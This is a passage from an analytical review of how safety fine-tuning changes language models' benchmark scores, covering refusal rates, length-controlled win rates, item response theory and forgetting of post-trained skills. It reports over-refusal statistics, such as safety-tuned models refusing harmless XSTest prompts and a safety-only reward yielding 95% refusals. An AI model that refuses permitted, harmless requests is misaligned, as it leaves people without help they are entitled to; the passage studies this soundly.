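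Safety-tuned models refuse harmless prompts at widely different rates depending on the training method. *SafeEvo* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B on XSTest's harmless questions that sound harmful. Supervised safety fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA raised the refusal rate from 0.8% to 18.8%, while the paper's own method raised it only to 1.6%. *PolicyAlign* (2026) likewise found that existing safety-training methods made models answer far fewer XSTest questions, while its own method kept compliance at 88.8%. Refusal rates on everyday prompts should be far lower, because all XSTest questions have borderline wording.

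Training can also cause over-refusal when it isn't meant to make a model safe. In *RSI Arena* (2026), AI agents trained a base model for a task that did not mention safety. One of the resulting models refused 22.8% of the harmless prompts in a safety test, compared with 2.4% for a reference model from NVIDIA.

On benchmarks with a right answer, evenly spread refusals lower scores more on easy tests than on hard ones, which is the opposite of the common account's pattern. A model that would have scored s, but refuses a share r of the items at random, scores s × (1 − r). Refusing 3% of items lowers the score by 2.8 points on a test where the parent model scores 94%, and by 0.8 points where it scores 27%. If harder benchmarks lose more points, over-refusal can be the cause only if the model refuses hard problems more often than easy ones. On IFEval the loss is a little smaller, because a brief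 refusal may still satisfy an instruction to stay under a word limit or avoid commas.

### Controls for length and style

Voters and judge models tend to prefer longer responses, and fine-tuning often changes length. AlpacaEval 2.0, an offline test with 805 prompts and a judge model, therefore has a length-controlled version. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes this version as fitting a logistic regression to separate the effects of quality and length on the judge's choices, then calculating what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. Live arenas can control for style in the same way by adding terms to the regression for features such as headings, lists and bold text.

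Correcting for response length can change whether a training method appears to help. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) compared several forms of general preference training on AlpacaEval. Most raised the model's raw win rate, but many lowered its length-controlled win rate, which suggests that part of the apparent gain came from longer responses.

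Safety fine-tuning on short refusals can teach a model to answer everything briefly, in which case its raw win rate will fall further than its length-controlled one. The length-controlled figure may then overstate the model's quality, because a shorter answer can leave out something the user needed.

### Scores before and after safety training

Arena-style scores for the same model before and after safety training are hard to find. The clearest pair is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), in which Alibaba researchers used reinforcement learning to make the small model Qwen3-4B safer. One version of the reward depended only on whether a separate model judged the response safe, while the other also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. The refusal rates below come from a safety test with 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones.

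| Mode | Reward | Arena-Hard v2 win rate | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Refusals in safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning trace | None (parent) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% | 12.9% |
| Without reasoning trace | Safety only | 8.5% | 19.5% | 42.0% | 96.6% |
| Without reasoning trace | Safety and helpfulness | 10.7% | 18.2% | 40.8% | 5.3% |
| With reasoning trace | None (parent) | 13.7% | 65.6% | 55.9% | 6.5% |
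| With reasoning trace | Safety only | 11.7% | 66.3% | 53.1% | 95.2% |
| With reasoning trace | Safety and helpfulness | 16.6% | 63.5% | 51.2% | 6.2% |

With the safety-only reward, the model refused nearly everything in the safety test but lost only one or two points on Arena-Hard. If it had also refused 95% of the Arena-Hard prompts, its win rate would have been close to zero. It must therefore have refused mostly prompts that resembled the training data, which is consistent with its steady AIME scores.

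The small falls may understate the loss. Arena-Hard compares every model with the same fixed opponent, and Qwen3-4B won so rarely before fine-tuning that its score had little room to fall. A drop in win rate from 9.5% to 8.5% is a loss of about 21 points on the rating scale, which would mean that the fine-tuned model wins about 47% of the time against the original. Chance could also produce a change of one or two percentage points on a few hundred prompts.

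With a reasoning trace, training on the reward for both safety and helpfulness raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.9 points but lowered GPQA by 4.7 and AIME by 2.1. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have concluded that safety training had improved the model. Part of the reward came from a model that scores the helpfulness of responses, so training aimed fairly directly at what arena judges reward.

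Safety training can lower an arena-style score even when the model rarely refuses harmless requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a model write attacks and defend against them, and rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They say that models trained with this reward alone rarely over-refuse but may score lower on AlpacaEval 2 because their open-ended conversation gets worse. To counter this, they added supervised training on responses the model had generated itself.

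Scores drop more with defences that act while the model generates its response, without safety fine-tuning. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) compared two such defences on Llama3-8B. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 63.5% without a defence, 37.0% with an existing method called SSD and 56.8% with the paper's own method. Both defences shortened the average response by about 15%, so length doesn't explain the 20-point gap between them.

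### A model that scored higher because it didn't stop

MT-Bench also uses a judge model, but the judge usually marks each response out of ten instead of choosing between two. The test has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare its own defence with circuit breakers. The circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B released by Zou and colleagues scored 7.20, well above the undefended model's 6.44. But when Wertheizer and colleagues retrained the model from the official recipe, their copy scored 0.18 below the undefended model.

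Wertheizer and colleagues trace the released model's high score to a technical error. Llama-3 marks the end of each turn in a conversation with a special token. The released model's settings instead name the token for the end of a whole text, and they infer that the model never learned to stop after its turn. In 120 of 160 responses, it finished its answer and then invented further turns of conversation. The retrained copy, which kept the original token, did this in none of its responses. The released model's responses to the opening questions were 58% longer on average than the undefended model's.

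The judge, a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewarded the extra text. On one programming question, both models wrote the same code, but the undefended model got 5 out of 10 and the released model, which added several invented turns of self-praise, got 9. The released model's largest gain by subject was 1.70 points, in maths. In the humanities, where rambling may have been easier to notice, it scored 1.25 points lower than the undefended model.

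The retrained copy had a much worse fault that barely showed in its MT-Bench score. Wertheizer and colleagues also gave it the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts of OR-Bench, and 77% of its responses were gibberish. Its measured refusal rate on those prompts had dropped by 48.6 points, because gibberish doesn't count as a refusal, and its MMLU score had fallen by only 1.6. A developer who looked only at refusals, MMLU and MT-Bench would have thought the model was slightly weaker but far more willing to answer. The makers of a competing defence trained this copy themselves, so the released model may behave differently.

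## How much of the pattern comes from the scoring scale?

If safety fine-tuning made a model slightly worse at everything by the same amount, its benchmark scores would still fall unevenly. A small loss of ability lowers the score only slightly on a test where the model gets nearly everything right, but much more on a test where it gets half right. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude from the scores that safety fine-tuning weakens harder skills more than easier ones.

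### An equal loss of ability costs unequal numbers of points

Exam designers separate the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the question with a set of methods called item response theory. In the simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Solving for θ − b gives ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logit, or log-odds, of p. If fine-tuning lowers ability by δ, the logit falls by δ on every question, easy or hard. The probability of a correct answer does not fall evenly. Its slope with respect to ability is p(1 − p), so for a small loss

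fall in p ≈ p(1 − p) × δ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95% or 5%, about a fifth as much. These are the exact results for a loss of 0.4 logits:

| Score before | Score after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.7% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 72.8% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 9.9 |
| 20% | 14.4% | 5.6 |
| 5% | 3.4% | 1.6 |

For starting scores between 95% and 50%, harder tests show larger drops, which fits the common account. Below 50%, the drops shrink again, so a very hard test can appear as little affected as a very easy one.

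The Rasch model fits language models' answers fairly well. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated question difficulties for 25 benchmarks, mostly from the answers of 12 language models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. It also tried a two-parameter model, which gives each question its own slope. Under a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the Rasch model scored better on 21 benchmarks, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The two-parameter model scored better on AIME 2024, though that fit had numerical problems.

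A question with slope a turns an ability loss of δ into a logit loss of a × δ. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that college mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics had the flattest slopes of all MMLU subjects. The same loss of ability would therefore tend to lower scores less on MMLU's maths questions than on its other questions, so a steady maths score is poor evidence that a model has kept its mathematical ability.

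Under the Rasch model, "equal loss" means that after safety fine-tuning, a language model has the score profile of a slightly less capable one. But a statistical model that describes differences between many language models may still misdescribe what fine-tuning does to one of them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we can't assume MMLU measures the same thing in models with different fine-tuning.

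### Ceilings, floors and lucky guesses

A benchmark needs many more questions to detect the same loss when the model's starting score is near the ceiling or the floor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-logit fall at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 400 questions if the model starts at 50%, 1,700 if it starts at 95% and 2,500 if it starts at 5%. These figures treat the two test runs as independent. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) relies on the same property, that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

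On multiple-choice tests the floor is well above zero. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, derive a correction by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Guesses are then wrong (k − 1)/k of the time, so for every k − 1 wrong answers there should be one lucky one. If a is the score, subtracting the lucky guesses leaves

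share known = a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) = (ka − 1)/(k − 1)

For example, s1.1-32B's score of 58.6% on GPQA implies 13.8% lucky guesses and 44.8% known answers. A model can forget only the answers it knows. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) attributes only about a third of one multimodal model's MMLU score to knowledge.

The correction fails if the model doesn't answer, or if it can rule out one or two options and so guesses better than chance. In Xie and colleagues' study, s1.1-7B scored 24.7% on GPQA after R1-ACT training, so its corrected score is slightly negative and has no logit.

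### The SafeChain results in logits

Huang and colleagues report only percentages, so the logit figures in the next table are calculated from those percentages, not taken from their paper. The GPQA logits are based on the share known instead of the raw score.

| Benchmark | Parent's score | Fall after SafeChain | The same in logits | Fall after DirectRefusal | The same in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
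| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 4.2 points | 0.45 | 42.8 points | 2.44 |
| GPQA | 58.6% | 7.1 points | 0.39 | 23.2 points | 1.62 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 10.0 points | 0.44 | 26.7 points | 1.47 |

The SafeChain losses more than double from the easiest test to the hardest when measured in points, but they are about equal in logits. A uniform loss of a little over 0.4 logits would therefore produce all three. The DirectRefusal losses differ in logits, and the largest is on the test that the parent model had mastered. Neither a uniform loss nor one concentrated in hard skills explains that pattern.

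The data are too imprecise to show that the losses in the SafeChain column are as similar as they look. If the tuned model had solved one more AIME problem, its loss on that test would have been 0.29 logits, and if it had solved one fewer, the loss would have been 0.61. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives 95% margins of roughly ±0.4 logits for MATH-500, ±0.5 for GPQA and ±1.1 for AIME, so a real difference of half a logit between tests could easily go undetected. The DirectRefusal ordering is also uncertain, because the gap between MATH-500 and GPQA is 0.8 logits with a margin of about 0.9.

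Scores also vary widely between runs of the same model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 5 to 15 points and was especially high on AIME 2024, so a ten-point fall on AIME between two single runs could be noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs.

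Even without noise, the logit of an average score isn't the average of the logits. If a model has a 99% chance of answering half the questions on a test correctly and a 1% chance on the rest, it scores 50% on average. A 0.4-logit loss on every question would lower that score by only 0.4 points, compared with 9.9 points if the model had started with a 50% chance on every question. Equal falls in the logits of three benchmark scores would therefore reflect equal losses of ability only if the difficulty of the questions were similarly spread in each benchmark.

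The questions in MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024 are not spread evenly by difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues placed each benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how far the average question would have to move to make the spread even. The distance was 0.164 for MATH-500 but only 0.080 for GPQA Diamond and 0.077 for AIME 2024. AIME also has no questions across a stretch of 0.179 on the scale. Sun, Yu and colleagues prove that if a change in ability falls entirely inside such a gap, no number of repeated runs will detect it. They state this for improvements, but the same argument applies to losses.

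Other studies' results are mixed when converted in the same way. Alpha-Align's losses on the 7B distilled model, which seemed to fit the common account closely, become 0.01 logits on MMLU, 0.51 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on AIME. The difference between the two maths tests disappears, but the gap between maths and MMLU remains, and the scoring scale can't account for it. On the 1.5B model, the same method lowered scores by 0.10 logits on MATH-500 and 0.76 on AIME. That looks like a loss on harder problems, though the AIME drop amounts to four problems.

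### Small errors add up over long solutions

A uniform loss can also do more damage on long tasks for a reason that has nothing to do with how anyone scores them. Errors compound over the steps of a solution as they do over the instructions in an IFEval prompt. With n steps, an error rate of e per step and no recovery from mistakes, the chance of success is

p = (1 − e)^n

Suppose safety fine-tuning raises the error rate per step from 1% to 2%. Over 5 steps, success falls from 95.1% to 90.4%. Over 50 steps, it falls from 60.5% to 36.4%. The fine-tuning didn't target long problems, but a user with a 50-step problem now gets a wrong answer most of the time. Converting the scores to logits doesn't remove the difference, because the 5-step task loses 0.72 logits and the 50-step task loses 0.98.

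In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model can finish with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps, where e is the error rate per step. Doubling the error rate roughly halves this length, from about 69 steps at 1% to about 34 at 2%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern when the research organisation METR gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. A model that assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 25%. Doubling a small error rate per step has almost the same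 effect as doubling the length.

More generally, if fine-tuning multiplies a small per-step error rate by r, a score of p becomes roughly p^r, however many steps the task has. This fits the SafeChain results on the three benchmarks about as well as a uniform logit loss does, so those results don't show which explanation is right. With r = 1.4, MATH-500 would fall to 88.4%, AIME to 27.7% and GPQA, after allowing for guesses, to 49.4%. The actual scores were 87.4%, 30.0% and 51.5%. No single value of r comes close to fitting the DirectRefusal results, because the error rate would have to rise about eightfold on MATH-500 but only slightly more than double on AIME.

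### When steps are not independent

The formula assumes that an error on one step doesn't affect the chance of getting the next one right. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but without a reasoning trace, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

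To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but recent reasoning models were unaffected by their earlier mistakes. In a model without a reasoning trace, a small rise in errors after safety fine-tuning could therefore lead to further errors and lower accuracy by more than the formula predicts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar dependence in agents that use software tools, where an off-course call is associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call is also off course.

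A model can still solve a long problem after several algebra errors if it notices and corrects them. Ord points out that human success rates in METR's data fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. This may be because people correct their mistakes, but mixing people of different ability would produce the same curve. If safety fine-tuning on short traces made a model check its work less, its scores on long problems would fall even if its error rate per step stayed the same.

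The error rate also has to stay constant as tasks get longer. It nearly did in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), where the rate of wrong moves in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle barely changed as the researchers added disks. The rate is less steady on maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote GSM8K problems with one clause fewer, one more or two more, and found that accuracy fell faster with each addition. They took this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

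The logistic scale can produce the faster fall without that explanation when a score starts high. If each clause lowers the score by 0.8 logits, 90% drops to 80.2% and then to 64.5%. A constant error rate would produce the opposite curve, with each extra step removing fewer points than the one before. But Mirzadeh and colleagues note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step, so their results can't show how the error rate changes with length.

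### Telling a scale effect from a loss of hard skills

If the pattern is a scale effect and questions that the parent answers correctly half the time fall to 40%, then questions it answers correctly 95% of the time should fall to about 93%, and those it answers correctly 5% of the time to a little over 3%. If the easy questions instead stayed at 95% and the hard ones dropped to 1%, the loss would be specific to hard skills. Checking this takes results for individual questions, with several attempts at each.

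Exam designers use a more general test, differential item functioning, to check whether two groups of equal ability have different chances of getting the same question right. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies it to a safety benchmark, comparing models from different developers after matching them on ability. For safety fine-tuning, the natural match for the tuned model is an ordinary, slightly weaker model with the same overall score. If fine-tuning lowered ability uniformly, the two should do equally well on hard questions. If the tuned model does worse on hard questions and better on easy ones, the scale can't be the whole explanation.

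Finding a fair match is difficult. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) avoided the matched-group test for translated benchmarks because language itself shifts a model's overall performance, and safety fine-tuning may do the same through refusals. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) doesn't require matched groups. It extends the Rasch model with a distance between each model and each question, which accounts for a model doing worse on some questions than its overall ability predicts. If safety fine-tuning specifically hurt performance on hard questions, the tuned model would move farther from those questions in particular.

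Testing for accumulated error requires a different check, such as the running-total task, where the steps stay equally easy and only their number changes. If the tuned model is slightly worse than its parent at a single step and much worse at fifty, accumulated error can explain the loss. If it is as good as its parent at a single step and still fails at fifty, the cause is how it handles length, such as stopping early or no longer checking its work.

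Xie and colleagues' study rules out a pure scale effect, at least if the questions in GSM8K and MATH-500 were similarly spread in difficulty. s1.1-7B started with almost equal scores on the two tests, so a uniform loss should have lowered both by almost the same amount. Its score fell further on MATH-500 in all three cases: 3.7 logits against 2.5 for GSM8K with DirectRefusal, 1.3 against 0.8 with STAR-1, and 2.9 against 2.1 with R1-ACT.

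If mastery is measured by the parent model's score, it can't explain the difference either, because the parent scored equally well on both tests. Errors that accumulate over the steps of a solution could explain it. Suppose GSM8K solutions take 5 steps and MATH-500 solutions take 20, and fine-tuning adds one percentage point to the error rate of every step. From a starting score of 81%, GSM8K would fall to 77% and MATH-500 to 66%.

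## Are the skills that fall hard ones, or ones learned late or weakly?

Competition maths, programming and detailed instruction-following are hard for many models, but models also gain much of their skill at them in post-training. Scores on these tasks may therefore fall after safety fine-tuning because the skills were learned weakly or late, rather than because the tasks are hard. If a model has learned a skill weakly, a small change to its weights could be enough to disrupt it. Further training could also pull the model back towards its pretrained state, so that it loses what post-training added.

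### What each hypothesis predicts

To make thin margins precise, suppose that on some question the model rates the right answer above the best wrong one by a margin m. Fine-tuning shifts the ratings a little, in effect at random, by a typical amount σ. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the right answer loses its lead with probability

P(answer flips) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A margin of 3σ leaves a 0.1% chance of a flip, and a margin of σ/2 leaves a 31% chance. Losses should therefore fall on questions that the parent model only just gets right, whether it learned them early or late. Some narrowly wrong answers should also turn right, so a benchmark score shows only the net change.

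If fine-tuning instead lowers every margin by the same amount, the thin-margins hypothesis is nearly the same as a uniform loss of ability in the Rasch model. It adds something only if two skills with the same score can withstand different amounts of disturbance.

The simplest version of late acquisition is also a formula:

score after fine-tuning = parent's score − λ × (parent's score − pretrained model's score)

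The term in brackets is the gain from post-training, and λ is the share of it that fine-tuning undoes. Under this formula, losses should be proportional to gains, regardless of the test's difficulty, and no score should fall below the pretrained model's. If post-training lowered a score, fine-tuning should raise it again.

The hypotheses that skills fall because they were learned late or because they were learned weakly often predict the same losses, since a skill taught in a short final stage of training may also be weak. To tell them apart, researchers need to test a skill that the model learned late but well, or early but poorly.

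### Losses after training on documents

The most direct test of whether skills learned late are the ones that fall used news articles instead of safety data. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained each of four finished models on 5,000 invented articles about changes in the world. The models learned the news, with Qwen-2.5-7B's score on questions about it rising from 15.5% to 40.9%.

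The researchers also ran seven unrelated benchmarks on the pretrained, parent and tuned versions of each model. BBH is a collection of reasoning and language puzzles, MuSR asks questions about long invented stories such as murder mysteries, and MATH-Hard consists of difficult competition problems. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, in per cent, with gains and losses in points:

| Benchmark | Pretrained | Parent | After training on news | Post-training gain | Later loss |
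|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 23.5 | 14.9 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 22.6 | 9.2 |
| MATH-Hard | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| MuSR | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The three abilities that post-training had improved by more than 20 points fell the most. Across the seven tests, the correlation between post-training gain and later loss was 0.83 in this model, 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning systematically moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

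The common account, that harder skills fall more, doesn't fit these results. Qwen-2.5-7B was much better at IFEval and HumanEval than at BBH or MMLU-Pro, yet it lost more on the first two. The scoring scale doesn't explain this either. BBH fell by only 1.4 points, whereas a uniform loss large enough to lower IFEval from 80.7% to 65.8% would have lowered BBH from 53.7% to about 35%, or somewhat higher allowing for lucky guesses.

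GPQA's stability is much weaker evidence that pretrained skills survive. The parent scored 30.3% on a test where guessing scores 25%, which implies that it could answer only about 7% of the questions without guessing. Qwen3-8B scored 25.3%, so there was almost no ability for fine-tuning to reduce. All four models scored around 40% on MuSR, which isn't far above guessing either, because its questions have only a few options. The evidence that these skills survive therefore comes mainly from BBH and MMLU-Pro.

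The high correlations might also arise because training on news articles disrupts long responses in general, regardless of when the model learned to write them. IFEval, HumanEval and MATH-Hard require the model to write out a text, a program or a worked solution, while the four tests on which scores mostly held are wholly or largely multiple choice. Post-training gain and answer format are so closely linked in these tests that the correlation can't separate their effects.

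One way to check is to look only at the three written tests. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of each post-training gain the news articles undid.

| Model | IFEval | HumanEval | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63% | 41% | 113% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 32% | 39% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 34% | 15% |

If safety fine-tuning undid a fixed share λ of what post-training had added, the figures in each row would be equal. They are roughly equal only for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the variation is noise, since HumanEval has just 164 problems. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the three gains were within about a point of each other, while the losses ranged from 9 to 25 points, so the size of the gains can't explain the differences in the losses.

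Some scores also fell below the pretrained level. Qwen-2.5-7B ended at 24.5% on MATH-Hard, compared with 27.4% for its pretrained version, and at 38.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 42.1%. Its GPQA score ended 0.7 points below the pretrained level, and Qwen3-8B's MuSR score ended 4.1 points below. These shortfalls are small, but they would not have occurred if the models had only returned to their pretrained state.

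### Why one model's BBH score rose

After training on the news articles, Qwen3-8B's BBH score rose from 47.4% to 53.9%, although nothing in the articles taught it to solve puzzles. Its pretrained version had scored 56.5%, so training on the articles reversed most of the loss from post-training. We would expect this rise if fine-tuning undoes what a model learned late, but difficulty or thin margins give no particular reason to expect it.

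The test conditions may have exaggerated the effect. Qwen3-8B can write a reasoning trace before it answers, but Padmanabhan and colleagues switched this mode off for BBH and MMLU-Pro because it lowered the scores sharply, to 11.3% on MMLU-Pro. The parent may therefore have known as much as the pretrained model but been worse at answering in this format. In that case, training on the articles weakened a habit and did not restore a lost skill.

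Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score moved in the opposite direction. Post-training had lowered it from 47.4% to 34.7%, so it should have risen again, but the news articles lowered it further, to 26.9%.

Training on a second set of documents gave weaker support for late acquisition. When the researchers trained the same four models on 3,226 biomedical documents, most losses were smaller than with the news documents. Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score, which had risen from 15.6% to 85.3% in post-training, didn't change. The correlations reported in the paper match those calculated from its news results. The same calculation on its biomedical results gives 0.71 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.80 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.18 for Qwen3-8B.

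The learning rate probably explains part of the difference, because the researchers used a lower one on the biomedical documents for every model except Qwen-2.5-3B. Training at a lower rate can evidently preserve even a very large gain from post-training.

If thin margins explain the losses, they should be larger the further a model moves from its parent, since σ grows. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on the training text, and compared it with the losses across several training methods. For the news articles, greater distance went with larger losses on IFEval and MATH-Hard (correlations between 0.22 and 0.54). For the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation used only six data points, so the results are only weak evidence against the thin-margins account.

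It is uncertain how far these findings apply to safety fine-tuning. The models learned the articles by predicting the next token of plain text, as in pretraining, so it would be natural for this training to revive pretrained behaviour. Safety data consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, so training on it may keep instruction-following in use even while it damages something else.

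### Equal scores can hide unequal strength

A benchmark score doesn't show how firmly a model holds a skill. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) created models that scored nearly the same but differed greatly in their resistance to later training. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, already solved 94.7% of 221 competition problems from MATH-500 when it reasoned before answering. Sheikh trained copies of it on its own correct solutions to other problems, which taught them little or no new mathematics.

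The "drilled" copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each. The "once-trained" copy trained on 4,480 different solutions once each, over the same number of updates. A third copy trained on the drilled problems just as often, but with a new solution almost every time. Sheikh then trained all three on ordinary instructions, and separately on short puzzles with only the answer as the target. In every test, the response had to begin with a reasoning trace, so a model couldn't fail just by answering immediately.

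| Copy | Before later training | After one pass over 8,544 instructions | After 20 harsh updates on instructions | After 20 harsh updates on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The harsh updates used three times the original learning rate. Only the drilled copy broke. The fresh-solutions copy had seen the same problems just as often, so the cause was repetition of the same texts, not the small number of problems.

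Late acquisition can't explain this result. The pretrained model could already solve almost all the problems, so a return to its pretrained state would have lowered the drilled copy's score by less than a point. Difficulty can't explain it either, because all three copies were given the same test. A skill can score near the maximum and still be fragile, so thin margins can reflect more than the scoring scale.

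However, the drilled copy's margin m doesn't seem to have been thin. Repetition made the model more certain of the choices it already favoured, which should widen its margins. Sheikh also made a copy about three-quarters as overconfident without repeating any texts, and it came through both harsh stages unharmed. More likely, the same later training moved the drilled copy further, giving it a larger σ rather than a smaller m.

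The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Sheikh registered predictions in advance and repeated the experiment with new problems and with other models. The drilled copy lost more every time, but after the harsh instruction stage its extra loss ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across runs of the 9B model. About three passes over the solutions did almost no harm in that model, but the same repetition caused a break in two others in one of the harsh tests. A few updates of reasoning practice restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

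### Do strongly held facts survive longer?

Researchers can test for thin margins more directly with single facts, because they can measure how reliably a model knows each one. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the codes for terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do (the code for "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739). The model already knew the codes for 43 of the 800 terms they sampled. They trained it on half of the 800 terms for 20 epochs and checked after each epoch which of the 43 it still got right.

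The model got 24 of the 43 facts wrong at some point. A Cox model was used to estimate how much each factor multiplied the risk that a still-correct answer would go wrong. Facts that appeared in the training data had about a tenth of the risk of those that didn't. Prior strength, measured by how often the model produced the right code in 50 random samples before training, multiplied the risk by 0.86 (95% interval 0.16 to 4.65).

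That interval is too wide to be evidence against the thin-margins explanation. Strong prior knowledge might cut the risk of forgetting by five-sixths or raise it more than fourfold. The same measure predicted very well which new facts the model would learn quickly, so it is informative. But the model could already recall all 43 facts, and may not have differed much in how strongly it knew them. Facts whose codes appear more often in the medical literature seemed to last longer, with a risk multiplier of 0.33 (interval 0.10 to 1.16), though chance could explain that too.

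The clearest result is that continued training on facts helped the model retain them, and this effect has little to do with how hard the facts were or when the model learned them. Ordinary safety data provides no training in either competition maths or school arithmetic, so lack of training alone can't explain why one falls further than the other.

### Well-learned tasks can spread a change further

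The thin-margins explanation also suggests that a well-learned skill should be hard to disturb, but the opposite happened in a small artificial language. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model the size of GPT-2-small from scratch on six tasks in five domains, which stand in for topics such as medicine or sport. Each task had two acceptable answers. In one task, the model could give either the last step of a sequence or the first.

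The researchers trained the model to prefer the first type of answer everywhere, then retrained it to give the second type for one task in one domain. They tested whether its answers for that task also changed in the other domains. The change spread more for tasks the model had performed more accurately beforehand. This was partly because well-learned tasks were easier to retrain, but a weaker trend remained after the researchers accounted for that.

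Askin and colleagues suggest that a model may use the same computation for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in all of them. A poorly learned task may be closer to a set of separate tricks. If this also holds in large models, learning a skill well could make it more susceptible to change during fine-tuning. The evidence is indirect, though. The trend is uncertain because it comes from only six tasks, and the model switched between two valid answers rather than losing an ability. Safety data also rarely includes the same task as a maths test.

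The researchers also varied how often the second type of answer appeared in pretraining, from 32.5% of examples to all of them. When it appeared in all of them, the model learned to prefer the first type only after pretraining. For the hardest task, increasing the share from 32.5% to 100% raised the spread of the second type to other domains from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretrained behaviour came back more readily where the model had learned the task poorly, so the timing and strength of learning may interact.

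Fine-tuning can also lower the scores of models that have had no post-training. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 pretrained models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They report that abilities far from that data got measurably worse. The models had no post-training, so the decline can't come from losing skills learned there. The lost skills might still have been learned late, because developers often save much of the maths and programming data for the end of pretraining.

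### Applying the hypotheses to safety data

Unlike these five studies, Huang and colleagues trained a finished model, s1.1-32B, to be safer. They also tested Qwen-32B-instruct, the model before reasoning training, so their results partly test whether the skills that fall are ones learned late. The table shows how many points reasoning training added and what share of that gain safety fine-tuning removed.

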